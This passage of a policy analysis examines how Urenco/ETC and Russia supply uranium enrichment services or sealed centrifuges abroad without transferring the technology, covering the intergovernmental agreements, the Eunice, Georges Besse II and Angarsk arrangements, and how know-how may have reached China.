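Much of the operators' daily work takes place at the two ends of the cascade. Uranium hexafluoride arrives as a solid in steel cylinders. Staff heat a cylinder until the solid turns directly into gas, feed the gas to the centrifuges, and freeze the enriched and depleted streams into separate cylinders. They also take samples to check the enrichment, and they blend batches to match a customer's order. The NRC expected the New Mexico plant, at its first planned size, to handle about 690 cylinders of natural uranium, 350 of product and 625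 of tails a year. Operators need a good understanding of pressure, temperature and uranium chemistry for this work, but they can do it without knowing how ETC winds a rotor.

The centrifuge's makers designed it to run for years without maintenance, and operators shut off a machine that fails. Their mechanics therefore do not learn the design by taking the machine apart, as they would with most industrial machines. A failed centrifuge still contains secrets, so the operator has to guard it like a working one. For this reason, the decommissioning plan for New Mexico covers the control of classified matter after the plant closes.

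ETC stays involved after the handover. An NRC list of pending licensing actions includes an August 2023 request to approve an information security plan for "ETC USA" under the New Mexico plant's licence, and it lists the operator's own plans separately. So ETC apparently keeps its own protected computer systems for its work at the plant, although Urenco wholly or partly owns both companies.

### Georges Besse II at full output

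The French plant received its licence in April 2007, for up to 8.2 million SWU a year and enrichment of up to 6%. Areva expected the first cascades to run in the first half of 2009, but according to the World Nuclear Association, the plant did not officially open until December 2010 and began commercial operation in April 2011. It reached its planned capacity of 7.5 million SWU a year at the end of 2016. Orano gives the total cost as €4 billion.

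For more than five years, the plant was producing enriched uranium while its owner was still adding cascades. ETC's assemblers and the customer's operators must have worked on the same site for much of that time. A black-box transfer of this kind continues for years after the first delivery, and staff have to follow the rules on who may enter which building on every working day of it. In October 2023 Orano decided to add another 2.5 million SWU a year of capacity, and it laid the foundation stone of the extension a year later.

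Sealed centrifuges let Areva avoid the electricity costs of its old diffusion plant without learning to make centrifuges itself, but it has to buy more from ETC whenever it wants to expand.

### Louisiana Energy Services and its American partners

Urenco took twenty years to open its American plant. In the early 1990s it formed a partnership with several American electricity companies called Louisiana Energy Services (LES). According to the NRC's *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Facility Licensing*, LES applied in January 1991 to build a plant of 1.5 million SWU a year at Homer, Louisiana, and withdrew the application in 1998. LES tried again at Eunice, New Mexico, and holds the licence for the plant there under its original name. Urenco USA's *Our history* attributes the choice of Eunice to strong local support.

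LES submitted its new application in December 2003. By then, Urenco held 70.5% of the partnership, the reactor company Westinghouse 19.5%, and the electricity companies Exelon, Duke and Entergy about 3.3% each. Dawson's promise that the American partners would not get the technology referred to these last four companies. Westinghouse's ultimate owner, the British state company British Nuclear Fuels, also held a third of Urenco. The three electricity companies had no other tie to Urenco.

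The centrifuge design was protected from these partners by a rule that only authorised individuals may see classified information, and by ETC's decision to show the partners nothing inside the machines. The 1992 agreement between the United States and Urenco's three founding governments would not have protected it by itself, because it permits the transfer of centrifuge technology, defined to include know-how, to the joint venture as a whole.

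Urenco bought out Westinghouse in the spring of 2006, shortly before the NRC granted the licence on 23 June. Exelon, Duke and Entergy left later, according to the NRC's *Louisiana Energy Services Gas Centrifuge Facility*, and Urenco became the sole owner. The plant started in June 2010. The Eunice plant is weaker evidence about excluding a business partner than its reputation suggests, because the four American companies probably never shared ownership of a running plant, and three of them were small shareholders who wanted a second source of fuel and had little reason to seek rotor designs.

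Host governments at every level were also kept outside the black box. Under the 2005 financing plan, Lea County, New Mexico, would hold legal title to the buildings and equipment for 30 years, which would give LES certain tax advantages. The county would have no authority to operate the plant or use it for anything else, and LES would buy everything back for one dollar at the end. Although the county would legally own the centrifuges, it would have even less right than the utilities to look inside them.

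The plant has since outgrown the 3 million SWU a year in the 2003 application. As of June 2026 it had 64 cascades and a capacity of 4.3 million SWU, about a third of American demand, according to POWER's *America's Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant*. The article dates the licence to 2010, but that was the year the plant started. Urenco is adding 700,000 SWU by 2027, and in June it announced a further 2.1 million from up to 24 cascades, which will start up between 2032 and 2036. Those cascades will each provide at least 87,500 SWU, against an average of about 67,000 for the current ones, so they must hold more machines or better ones.

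Urenco has to order these centrifuges from ETC like any other customer. A spokesman told POWER that the company had committed to secure enough machines for 4.6 million SWU of expansion across its sites, and that installing them over a decade would leave time to increase manufacturing. LES also began enriching uranium to higher levels at the plant. The original application set a ceiling of 5% uranium-235. In September 2025 the NRC allowed up to 10%, and in December LES produced its first uranium at 8.5%.

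### How the regulator learned enough to license the plant

The NRC could not judge a plant's safety without being allowed to know what was in it, so the governments dealt with this before settling anything else. In April 1990 they signed a short agreement, printed as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Three Governments of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (1990), which let Urenco send the future joint venture the classified and commercial information it needed to obtain American licences. LES filed its Louisiana application nine months later.

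The classified information went first to the NRC, by diplomatic bag or another secure channel between governments, and only then to the joint venture. The NRC had to protect it at least as strictly as the European governments did, and could not lower its classification without their consent. The agreement also allowed people outside government to see documents where the licensing process required it, under rules against wider disclosure. This concession was sensible because American law requires a public hearing before the NRC can license an enrichment plant.

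The 1990 agreement had a term of only one year, and the governments extended it while they negotiated a longer one. They signed the new agreement in Washington on 24 July 1992, and it took effect on 1 February 1995. Germany's law gazette printed the text in *Gesetz zu der Vereinbarung vom 24. Juli 1992* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1994). The new agreement keeps the NRC as the first recipient of classified information and applies the same arrangement to the plant's construction and operation. Only individuals authorised by the NRC or one of the European security agencies may have access. The centrifuge technology may leave the United States only for another country party to the agreement.

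The NRC had leverage because it could refuse the licence. After LES applied for the New Mexico plant, the NRC sent it lists of questions, and LES answered the first of them within a month. LES took longer to answer questions about the cost of closing the plant, and two of the answers contained commercial secrets that the NRC kept out of the public file. The review took 30 months and included a contested hearing and a mandatory one.

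It is not public how much of the design the regulator saw, but the subjects of its safety evaluation suggest that it did not need to see all of it. The evaluation covers accidental chain reactions, fires, chemical leaks, radiation, emergencies and the eventual clean-up. These dangers depend mainly on how much uranium is in each part of the plant, how enriched it is and what happens if a pipe or casing breaks. A regulator needs to know whether a failing rotor could breach its casing much more than it needs to know how the rotor is made.

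American rules restrict foreign control of companies that hold classified information, so foreign ownership would normally have been an obstacle. The Department of Energy advised the NRC to waive the extra protections, saying they would bring "no additional benefit" to national security. The advice makes sense because the foreign owner had brought the secrets into the country.

A more serious risk for Urenco was that the NRC also dealt with a competitor. The United States had run its own centrifuge programme until 1986, and the American company USEC later revived it. The NRC licensed USEC's test cascade in February 2004 and its planned commercial plant in April 2007, so for more than two years it was reviewing two rival centrifuges at once. The 1992 agreement forbids the US government to use the European information for any other purpose, including commercial ones, without the consent of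 the three governments. If information leaks, the NRC must tell the European side without delay, but only the United States may investigate and prosecute. The Europeans can only submit evidence.

### A dispute over what the host may do with the uranium

Article III of the 1992 agreement also allows the United States to use the machines, the plant and the enriched uranium only for "peaceful, non-explosive purposes". The same restriction applies to any "special nuclear material" (a legal category that includes plutonium) made with that uranium. The restriction led to an argument over tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that increases the power of American nuclear warheads.

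The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal electricity company, had contracted to buy enrichment from Eunice for its reactors. The government also used TVA reactors to make tritium for nuclear weapons, by placing lithium rods in the core to absorb neutrons. A reactor doing this with uranium from Eunice would generate civilian electricity and supply the weapons programme at the same time. In a Congressional Research Service memorandum, *Peaceful Use Restrictions on Uranium Enriched at the Urenco Uranium Enrichment Facility*, Garvey (2012) found two ways to read the peaceful-use clause.

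The broad reading forbids this use because the uranium would help, however indirectly, to make warheads. A mainly peaceful purpose for the reactor would not be enough, because the clause includes the word "only". The narrow reading is based on the list of materials in Article III. Tritium is not special nuclear material, so tritium made with Eunice uranium falls outside the restriction. The drafters would have had no reason to mention plutonium and similar products separately if the clause already covered every later use of the uranium. The broad reading might also stop an ordinary power station from selling electricity to a military base.

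Urenco's lawyers had outlined an argument like the narrow one in a 2008 letter to the US government. The Department of Energy still held that only uranium enriched with American technology could fuel a reactor that makes tritium. Garvey could not tell whether the department considered this a legal duty or a matter of policy, but he noted that American courts give great weight to the government's reading of an agreement. He knew of no way for a private company to force a change.

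The narrow reading fits the wording better because it gives every part of the clause a function. In practice the department's view decided the matter. A country that relies on someone else's centrifuges may thus be unable to use the largest enrichment plant on its soil for its weapons programme, even when the supplier is willing to interpret the terms generously. The United States could accept this restraint as long as it had stocks of unrestricted uranium or hoped to revive a centrifuge of its own.

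### The 2011 agreement and data that American law keeps at home

The 1992 agreement covered one plant. When Areva also decided to build in the United States, the governments needed new terms that included France and reflected the creation of ETC. They signed these in Paris on 24 February 2011, and they took effect on 31 January 2012. The text, published as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Agreement between the Government of the United States of America* (2012), applies to new American plants that use ETC technology and belong to Urenco or Areva. It expressly leaves Eunice under the 1992 agreement. The 1992 agreement probably also covers the enlargement that Urenco announced in 2026, because it will be on the same site under the same licence, although Urenco describes it as a new enrichment plant.

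Most of the terms repeat those of 1992, including the peaceful-use clause and the rule that classified information goes first to the NRC. The secrecy rules bind the parties for as long as the technology remains in the United States, even after the agreement ends. The NRC must tell the European governments about any leak in the United States, but they must tell the NRC about leaks elsewhere only if the information originated in the United States.

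An annex deals with the risk that American law could bar ETC from learning how its own centrifuges perform. Measurements from a European centrifuge running in the United States can count as Restricted Data, a category of nuclear secrets under American law. Both the 1992 and the 2011 agreements avoid this problem with the legal argument that the United States does not disclose a secret if it tells ETC, Urenco or Areva only what they already know.

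The 2011 procedure for checking that the data really are familiar begins with a Technology Guide for each plant, which ETC and its owners write and the US government must accept. The guide lists the kinds of classified data they expect, with the highest and lowest values for each measure of performance, and describes the known faults, including what a failed centrifuge may reveal. They must support it with records from plants outside the United States, to prove in advance what they already know.

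An American citizen approved by the NRC checks the data against the guide before the plant sends them abroad. If a reading falls outside the expected range, the plant holds it back and the US government examines it. If the government thinks the reading may be new, it consults the Europeans without showing them the reading, and they can try to prove that they have seen such results before. Data found to be new stay in the United States. The NRC also audits a random sample of the data already sent abroad, every year or at another fixed interval.

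The rules also protect ETC's two owners, Areva and Urenco, from each other. If data are familiar to ETC but new to Areva, ETC may receive them but may not show them to French citizens. If the data are new to Urenco instead, ETC may not show them to British, German or Dutch citizens. ETC would in effect have to restrict its own engineers' access by citizenship.

The annex acknowledges that the check before transmission is subject to "limitations based on the presence of personnel" from ETC, Urenco or Areva who give technical support at the plant. These staff can defeat the procedure, because an engineer at the control panel sees a machine behave strangely before any classifier has opened the file. The governments considered the transfer of truly new data a remote possibility, which is plausible when the machines have already run for years in Europe, but less so for a new model that enters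 service in America first.

### Areva's Idaho plant and Orano's plans for Tennessee

Areva never began building the plant for which the governments had negotiated. It applied in December 2008 to build near Idaho Falls, and in 2009 asked to double the planned capacity. The World Nuclear Association put the original project at $2 billion and 3.3 million SWU a year. The NRC granted a licence in October 2011, a few months before the Paris agreement took effect. Orano asked the NRC to end the licence in May 2018, and the NRC did so that August. The 2011 data procedure has therefore never been used at the kind of plant it was written for.

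In March 2026, Orano applied for a licence for Project IKE, its planned enrichment plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. According to POWER, the plant would have a capacity of 7.4 million SWU a year and use the ETC centrifuge technology already running at Georges Besse II. The Paris agreement should apply without amendment, because its definition of Areva includes the company's subsidiaries and legal successors.

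The US Department of Energy has awarded the project $900 million, nearly a fifth of the expected cost. Under the Paris agreement, this money does not entitle the department to the centrifuge design, and the uranium will carry the same peaceful-use restriction that kept uranium enriched at Eunice from being used to produce tritium. The department appears to be covering both needs, as it has awarded another $900 million to a subsidiary of Centrus (formerly USEC) to enrich uranium to between 10 and 20% for advanced reactors. In December 2025 Centrus also began manufacturing its own centrifuges to produce ordinary reactor fuel at its Ohio site, where it expects the first new capacity in 2029. Orano's plant would be larger and use a proven machine, but Americans know how to make the Centrus machine.

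## How the Angarsk centre gives shareholders enriched uranium but no technology

The French and American plants put sealed centrifuges in the customer's country. Russia keeps its centrifuges at Angarsk, in Siberia, and sells other states shares in a company called the International Uranium Enrichment Centre (IUEC). Shareholders can order enriched uranium and collect dividends, but they receive no enrichment technology, so the arrangement is the services-only model with part-ownership added. Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia have each bought 10%. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 tested what a share is worth to a shareholder when the supplier attacks it.

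### From an offer to Iran to a company in Siberia

The idea began as a way to stop Iran from enriching uranium. In November 2005, according to Loukianova's late-2008 paper *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*, Russia's foreign minister travelled to Tehran and offered Iran joint ownership of an enrichment venture in Russia. Iran would have sent part-processed uranium there and received material for reactor fuel. Iran already knew from its stake in Eurodif that shares could come without technology, and it dismissed the offer. A few days before it was to discuss the plan with a Russian delegation in January 2006, Iran announced that it would restart enrichment at home.

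At a summit of former Soviet states on 25 January 2006, President Vladimir Putin made the offer general, proposing a network of international centres that would sell enrichment and other fuel services under the control of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites. Russia set out the plan in *Communication received from the Resident Representative of the Russian Federation* (2007), which the IAEA circulated. A country that kept its non-proliferation commitments would receive the promised services "whatever the turn of events". The first centre would be at Angarsk.

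Angarsk suited this purpose because a visitor could learn little there. The World Nuclear Association's *Russia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle* describes it as the only Russian enrichment plant outside a closed city, with no history of defence work. The US Embassy in Moscow's *Progress on the Russian International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2009), a diplomatic cable written after US officials toured the site, adds that the plant does no centrifuge research. Russia develops and makes its centrifuges mainly at Novouralsk and St Petersburg. Angarsk therefore had finished centrifuges and people to run them, but not the people who designed them or the factories that made them.

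Kazakhstan, which mined a lot of uranium but could not enrich it, became the first partner. Russia and Kazakhstan signed an agreement on 10 May 2007, and it took effect on 3 August. The text is in the Government of Kazakhstan's *Об утверждении Соглашения между Правительством Республики Казахстан и Правительством Российской Федерации* (2007). Tenex, Russia's nuclear export company, and Kazatomprom, Kazakhstan's state uranium company, founded the IUEC and registered it that September as an open joint-stock company under Russian law.

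### A tenth of the company for less than $100,000

Ukraine bought its shares in October 2010 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Ukraine is a full member of the International Uranium Enrichment Center*, 2010). Armenia followed in 2012 (World Nuclear News, *Ukraine contract for international enrichment centre*).

| Date | Russia | Kazakhstan | Ukraine | Armenia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 90% | 10% | none | none |
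| October 2010 | 80% | 10% | 10% | none |
| May 2012 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Each foreign stake came out of the Russian holding. Tenex's general director told American diplomats in November 2007 that the goal was to reduce that holding to 51%, according to the US Embassy in Moscow's *Angarsk International Uranium Enrichment Center* (2007). Two years later Tenex described the floor as 50% plus one share, which would give Russia much the same control. Russia never came near either figure because no fourth foreign partner bought in, and it still holds a stake of about 20% that it was willing to sell.

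Joining was slow even for willing states, because both Russia and Kazakhstan must approve each new member. Russia approved Ukraine's entry in February 2009, but Kazakhstan did not do so until January 2010. Armenia signed an agreement with Russia in February 2008 and bought its shares more than four years later. Tenex's staff complained to the embassy that the Kazakh government was notoriously slow with documents.

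A stake in the Angarsk centre cost too little for money to be an obstacle. The company's entire capital was 26 million roubles, a little under $1 million in 2009, so a tenth share cost 2.6 million roubles. Armenia paid the equivalent of $77,530 for its stake. A tenth of the French plant, Georges Besse II, would have cost about €400 million. At the 2022 spot price of $92 per SWU, Armenia's payment would have bought about 840 SWU, roughly two days' supply for one large reactor. So the stake does not pay for enrichment capacity, and shareholders pay separately for whatever they order.

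### What a shareholder can ask for

Article 5 of the 2007 agreement entitles shareholders to dividends, a part in management, and the information they need about the centre's production and business. Each member country has a seat on the board. Shareholders also get priority for enrichment, and Ukraine expected its stake to bring a better price. But customers do not have to be shareholders, and Tenex was ready to serve other countries.

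In a 2007 statement, Russia presented the dividends as an economic incentive to join. By 2009, Tenex officials were telling the embassy that dividends would be small because the investments were small, and that Russia saw the centre as a "political, rather than a commercial endeavor". They were then inviting countries that wanted to show their good standing under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Shareholders also take on obligations. Enriched uranium that leaves Russia through the centre may go only into fuel for power reactors, not into weapons or any other military use. These limits apply until the uranium has been used up, even if the agreement ends first.

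A shareholder has few remedies if Russia fails to deliver. The agreement provides for negotiation between the governments but not for arbitration. A joint commission with equal numbers of members from Russia and Kazakhstan considers disputes, but it can only make recommendations. It decides by consensus, so Russia can block any finding against itself. The commission was supposed to meet twice a year, yet by August 2009 it had not met for a year.

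### A centre without centrifuges

The IUEC began with no enrichment capacity of its own. It passed its orders to the neighbouring Angarsk Electrolysis Chemical Complex, which the Russian state owned. *International Uranium Enrichment Centre (IUEC) in Angarsk (Russia) and the International Assurances* (Ruchkin, 2007) presents this as a temporary arrangement until Russia had converted the plant into a joint-stock company. The centre could then acquire capacity in exchange for some of its own shares, and its shareholders might later pay for new cascades. The 2007 agreement also committed both governments to help the centre buy shares in the plant.

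Two years later, Tenex had no plans at the time for the centre to own capacity. The centre might buy shares in the plant if orders became steady, but this would count as foreign investment in a "strategic enterprise" and need special rules. At first, then, the shareholders owned part of a company that bought enrichment from someone else, and they had no ownership of the centrifuges, even indirectly.

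Owning centrifuges would not have given shareholders the technology either. Ruchkin wrote that the know-how "shall not be transferred" to other shareholders even if they financed new cascades, and Tenex told the embassy that owning shares in the plant would not give them the technology. Russia also told the IAEA that it "will not transfer to IUEC participants the uranium enrichment technology". In 2007 KASE, the Kazakh stock exchange, carried a Russian official's assurance that everything about the project would be open except the production technology.

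Article 9 of the agreement turns these statements into law. Russia may not use the agreement to transfer enrichment technology, equipment, instruments, materials or design solutions, in whole or in part, to Kazakhstan, to the other member states and their companies, or to the IUEC itself. Article 12 separately excludes state secrets. Even the centre's staff may enter the plant only as Russian law allows.

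This arrangement is simpler than the one at ETC, where the jointly owned company has the secrets. A Kazakh or Armenian director of the IUEC could read every paper in the office and learn nothing about rotors, because the company has no papers about them. The information shareholders receive about "production" covers orders, quantities and deliveries.

Russia gives participants no equipment, not even sealed equipment, although Loukianova calls the Russian technology a "black box" for them. The agreement guarantees access to enrichment capacity, which the World Nuclear Association describes as access to "enrichment technology". The ban on technology transfers covers only those made under this agreement, and Russia had already sold centrifuges to China under another.

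Visitors sometimes see the outside of the centrifuges, though shareholders have no right to such a visit. The American officials saw a small part of one centrifuge hall during their visit in July 2009, and the plant has often invited foreign journalists and nuclear specialists. Russia evidently thought that a guided look at closed casings revealed little, and that it could choose its visitors.

### The other Russian-Kazakh enrichment company

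Kazakhstan also held a much larger stake in a different company with a similar name, the Uranium Enrichment Center (UEC), which Tenex and Kazatomprom founded in equal shares in October 2006. According to KASE's *Russia's OJSC UEIP will take part in Russian-Kazakh project center for uranium*, they wanted enough capacity to process 6,000 tonnes of natural uranium a year. The UEC was a commercial venture between two countries, with no plan to admit others.

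The partners first planned to expand the Angarsk plant. They shelved that plan in 2010 and turned to existing capacity at Novouralsk, as the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* explains. In 2013 the UEC acquired 25% plus one share of the Novouralsk plant, the largest in Russia. Kazatomprom owned half of the UEC, so unlike the IUEC's shareholders, it indirectly owned about an eighth of a working centrifuge plant.

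In 2020 Kazatomprom sold all but one of its UEC shares to TVEL, Rosatom's fuel company, for 6.253 billion roubles, or about $100 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Kazakh-Russian enrichment JV completes share sale*. This was about 2,400 times the rouble price of a 10% stake in the IUEC. Kazatomprom kept its last share to preserve its right to buy enrichment on terms already agreed with TVEL, according to AKIpress' *Kazatomprom seeks to sell 50% of shares to Russia* (2020).

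Kazatomprom could give up almost its whole investment and still buy enrichment, because that right depended on its agreement with the Russian side, which required only a single share. After fourteen years as half-owner, Kazakhstan had made money from enrichment but still had no plant of its own.

### Few partners and uncertain deliveries

It is unclear how much enriched uranium the IUEC has delivered. In 2009 it planned contracts for 500,000 to 600,000 SWU a year, about a fifth of the Angarsk plant's capacity and enough for three or four large reactors. It hoped to sign the first, with Kazakhstan, in early 2010. Its contract with Ukraine dates from 2012, and the first shipment was due by the end of that year.

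The Ukrainian contract made only a limited change to how Ukraine got its fuel. TVEL already supplied most of that fuel and included enrichment in the price. Under the new contract, Ukraine would supply natural uranium and buy enrichment as a separate service arranged by the centre, and TVEL would make the enriched uranium into fuel assemblies. The uranium would still pass through Russian state companies at every step after mining.

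The centre's more certain achievement is the reserve of enriched uranium it looks after. The IAEA's *International Uranium Enrichment Centre* reports that Russia placed 120 tonnes at Angarsk in November 2010 and that the reserve has been available since February 2011. It holds roughly enough for two full loads of a large reactor. The WISE Uranium Project's *New Uranium Conversion/Enrichment and Nuclear Fuel Plant Projects* values it at about $250 million, more than 250 times the centre's capital. But the reserve is open to any IAEA member in good standing that cannot buy fuel for political reasons, so a state does not need shares to benefit.

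In 2009 the Russian side wanted to find partners outside the former Soviet Union quickly, so that the centre would not look purely post-Soviet. It had discussed membership with South Korea, Japan, China, South Africa and several European countries, but none joined. Uzbekistan declined. Rosatom's head announced in October 2010 that Mongolia would sign within days, but Rosatom's *LEU bank in Kazakhstan approved* (2015) does not list Mongolia as a member. India received an offer around 2007, but it lapsed when Russia made membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty a condition.

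### How Ukraine left without selling its shares

Ukraine began to look for other suppliers of enriched uranium after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Its state nuclear company, Energoatom, signed its first contract for enriched uranium from Areva in April 2015, according to World Nuclear News' *Areva wins deal to supply Energoatom with enriched uranium* (2015). Energoatom signed a contract with Urenco in August 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *Urenco signs Ukrainian contract* (2016). Ukraine was still a shareholder at Angarsk when Energoatom signed both contracts.

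After the full invasion of 2022, Energoatom stopped using any Russian nuclear materials and services. On 5 February 2023 Ukraine put the IUEC itself under sanctions for fifty years, according to BlackSeaNews' *AO Mezhdunarodnyy Tsentr po Obogashcheniyu Urana (International Uranium Enrichment Centre JSC)*. Yet the centre still listed Ukraine as a participant in October 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association. No member has formally left, so Ukraine is still formally a shareholder.

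Putin's guarantee was supposed to hold through any change in the international situation. It was meant to protect customers whose supplier cut them off for political reasons, with Russia as the reliable alternative. It did not provide for a war between Russia and a shareholder. When Russia went to war with Ukraine, Ukraine's board seat and place in the queue were useless, and it kept its reactors supplied because Western companies could sell it the same service.

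Kazakhstan has stayed in the IUEC, but after nineteen years it still does not treat its enrichment supply as settled. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Стратегия развития атомной отрасли Республики Казахстан до 2050 года* (2026) notes that the country still has no enrichment or conversion plants, and that the government is considering several ways to secure enrichment services, taking geopolitics and cost into account. This suggests that IUEC membership has not solved the problem.

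### Whether any state gave up its own enrichment

Russia wanted the centre to discourage new national enrichment plants. In *The Angarsk IUEC Wants You!*, Loukianova (2008) summarises the bargain as offering members advantages that should outweigh the disadvantages of doing without a domestic fuel cycle. Published accounts differ on whether members must promise to do without one. Loukianova writes in her longer paper that the centre's charter requires participants to forgo enrichment at home, while the IAEA describes the project as meant to provide access without "restricting development of national nuclear fuel cycle programmes".

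The 2007 agreement fits the IAEA's account better. It requires members to honour the Non-Proliferation Treaty and share the centre's aims, and it directs the service "mainly" to states that are not developing enrichment. It does not require members to forgo enrichment. A stricter charter would bind the companies that hold the shares, and a government that later decided to pursue enrichment would risk little more than a stake worth less than $100,000 and a place in the queue.

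Ukraine is the member that the centre most plausibly kept from enriching uranium itself, since it had considered national enrichment before it joined and never built a plant. But it could buy enrichment abroad throughout, first from Russia and then from the West, so it might well have made the same choice without shares in the centre. Kazakhstan had no plant when it joined. Some observers doubted that a country so rich in uranium would forgo one, but Loukianova reports that it committed to do so. Armenia has one reactor and little reason to enrich uranium itself.

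The idea was meant for Iran, which was building enrichment plants, but Iran never joined despite Russia's repeated invitations. According to Oneindia's *Russia touts Siberian uranium enrichment centre* (2007), Tehran appeared to balk at renouncing its right to enrich. The states that did join were unlikely to build enrichment plants.

### A safe model or a supply contract with a share certificate

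The Angarsk arrangement is hard to improve on as protection for the technology. Partners have no machines to copy, re-pipe or seize, and no staff who learn to run them. If Russia had instead built a sealed plant in Ukraine, one of the partners, thousands of its centrifuges would have been on enemy territory in 2022. Under the Angarsk scheme, Russia lost a customer but no know-how. The scheme was also cheap to set up, because the plant already existed and had spare capacity.

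Critics could reply that any contract to buy enriched uranium also transfers no technology. By 2007 the Angarsk plant already had partners in China, Finland, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Britain and the United States, none of which held shares in the IUEC. They gained no more technology from their purchases than Ukraine did. Keeping the plant in Russia protects the technology, and the shares add nothing to that protection.

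The shares add an agreement between governments, a board seat, priority over other customers and perhaps a lower price. Priority could be valuable in a shortage if Russia honoured it. But Russia controls the company, the plant and the export licences, so a shareholder depends on Russian goodwill about as much as an ordinary customer does. Describing the IUEC as a supply contract with a share certificate is therefore mostly fair. A state that wants its own enrichment because it distrusts foreign suppliers has little reason to change its mind for a minority stake in a company that one of them controls.

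## How know-how leaks from a black-box plant

Foreign shareholders at Angarsk can learn little about Russian centrifuges because the machines stay in Siberia, but a state that hosts a black-box plant has thousands of centrifuges on its own soil for decades. China, which Russia began supplying with centrifuges in the 1990s, is the main test of how much a host can learn. It now makes its own centrifuges, but it is still unclear how much the Russian machines helped.

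### Six ways to learn from a plant

The most direct way for a host to gain know-how is to open a machine. The host can then see the shape of the parts and test their materials, but it does not learn how they were made.

Urenco tries to keep even the appearance of its centrifuges secret. In 2012 the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, published a photograph of cascades at Urenco's Dutch plant, which it had found in the IAEA's image bank. According to *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), Urenco had the picture taken down from both places, and its security office opposed letting the Archive use it. Other publications had been printing the picture for years, so removing it could not have protected much.

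Someone who watches the installation learns how to handle centrifuges, connect them and bring them up to speed, but not how to make them. These skills are useful because the machines are delicate and tend to fail when they speed up or slow down, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp note in Physics Today (2008). Suppliers can prevent this kind of learning by sending their own installers.

It is harder to stop the host's staff from learning while they run the plant. Albalawi lists flow rates, stage arrangement and separation efficiency among the data a supplier may want to withhold, but operators need some of this to do their jobs. Over the years they also learn how often machines fail and how well a good one performs. Albalawi warns that such knowledge could fill gaps in a host's own centrifuge programme. It is much less useful to a host that has no programme.

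Safety licensing gives the host country's regulator some information about the plant, as it did in the United States, but little about how the centrifuges are made. The risk of a leak is greater where the regulator also regulates a domestic competitor. In 2012 China's nuclear safety agency licensed the construction of a plant with Chinese centrifuges at Hanzhong, and ten months later it approved preparations to start up a Russian-supplied plant on the same site.

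Declarations to international inspectors create a similar problem. A non-nuclear-weapon state must give the IAEA design information about an enrichment plant before building it, so the state has to get that information from the supplier. The declarations cover the plant and its uranium, not how its machines are made. But when Russia, China and the IAEA worked out how to inspect the Chinese plants, they proposed measuring product flow, enrichment and separative work inside the cascade hall. Some of these are performance data that a supplier would prefer to keep to itself.

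A host can also hire the supplier's staff, who may know things that can't be learned from the machines or documents. An experienced engineer can explain why a part keeps failing and show someone else how to fix it. One person rarely knows the whole process, especially where the supplier limits access by task, but a host can hire several people. AI companies have the same problem when researchers change employers.

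### Russia's centrifuges in China

China had worked on centrifuges for decades before it bought any. According to *China's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Zhang, 2015), research began in 1958, and a pilot plant ran at Hanzhong in Shaanxi province in the mid-1980s. The plant did not work well, and in the early 1990s China decided to replace it with a Russian one.

*Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin 2004) explains that Russia's nuclear ministry was desperate for money at the time. The two governments signed an agreement in December 1992, and a contract for the first 500,000 SWU a year followed in March 1993, at an estimated price of $150 million. The table gives Zhang's figures for the civilian centrifuge plants running by 2015. Several of the capacities for Chinese machines are estimates based on satellite images and conversations with Chinese experts.

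| Plant | Origin of the centrifuges | SWU a year | Start of operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanzhong 1 | Russia | 200,000 | February 1997 |
| Hanzhong 2 | Russia | 300,000 | January 1999 |
| Lanzhou 1 | Russia | 500,000 | July 2001 |
| Lanzhou 2 | China | 500,000 | July 2010 |
| Lanzhou 3 | China | 500,000 | December 2012 |
| Hanzhong 3 | Russia | 500,000 | 2013 |
| Emeishan 1 | China | 800,000 | About 2013 |
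| Hanzhong 4 | China | 1,200,000 | 2014 |

By these figures, Chinese machines provided 3 million SWU a year by 2015, twice as much as the Russian ones.

Chinese operators did not see inside the Russian centrifuges during assembly, but the secrecy had limits. Although the two sides signed an agreement on protecting equipment and confidential information, Bukharin reports that Russia shrouded only certain sensitive equipment, not the centrifuges, so Chinese staff could presumably see the casings. Russia also started up a pilot cascade in November 1994 to train Chinese workers, who have run the plants ever since.

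The centrifuges were hard to guard because there were so many. Zhang identifies those in the first three plants as Russia's sixth generation, which provide about 2.5 SWU a year each. Plants with a total capacity of 1 million SWU a year would have held about 400,000 of them, and losing one would hardly have affected output. Neither Bukharin nor Zhang reports that China took one apart, but the casings alone could not have prevented it. IAEA inspectors visit the first two Hanzhong plants, mainly to detect missing uranium rather than copied machines.

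Some of the Russians expected the sale to hurt them later. Bukharin quotes one participant as saying, "We are doing this at our own peril; but the money is good." Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, pointed out that the technology was 15 years old and that Russia planned to equip its own plants with machines 1.5 to 2 times as productive by 2000. He was relying on Russia's technical lead as well as secrecy.

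### Whether China learned from the Russian machines

The China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), the state company that runs the plants, produced its first centrifuge in 2002, five years after the first Russian-supplied plant started. It began building a demonstration plant at Lanzhou in 2007 and started it up in 2010. According to World Nuclear News' *China builds uranium enrichment centrifuge*, the company said it had "fully grasped" the technology after "a long period of painstaking research".

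Zhang thinks the Chinese design is "likely based on the Russian technology". He says "localization" began as the Russian plants arrived, and that timing is consistent with his view. He also learned from Chinese experts that the Chinese machines at Hanzhong stand in stacks several layers high, as centrifuges do in Russian plants. But anyone who had walked through a Russian cascade hall would have seen the stacks, so the similarity does not show that China copied anything inside the casing.

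The Chinese design may have had other sources. The arms control analyst Jeffrey Lewis writes in *China's New Centrifuge Plants* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013) that China developed a centrifuge in 1981 from material published abroad. A. Q. Khan, who ran Pakistan's centrifuge programme, claimed to have "put up a centrifuge plant" near Hanzhong before 1985. Neither Lewis nor Zhang could establish how much Khan contributed.

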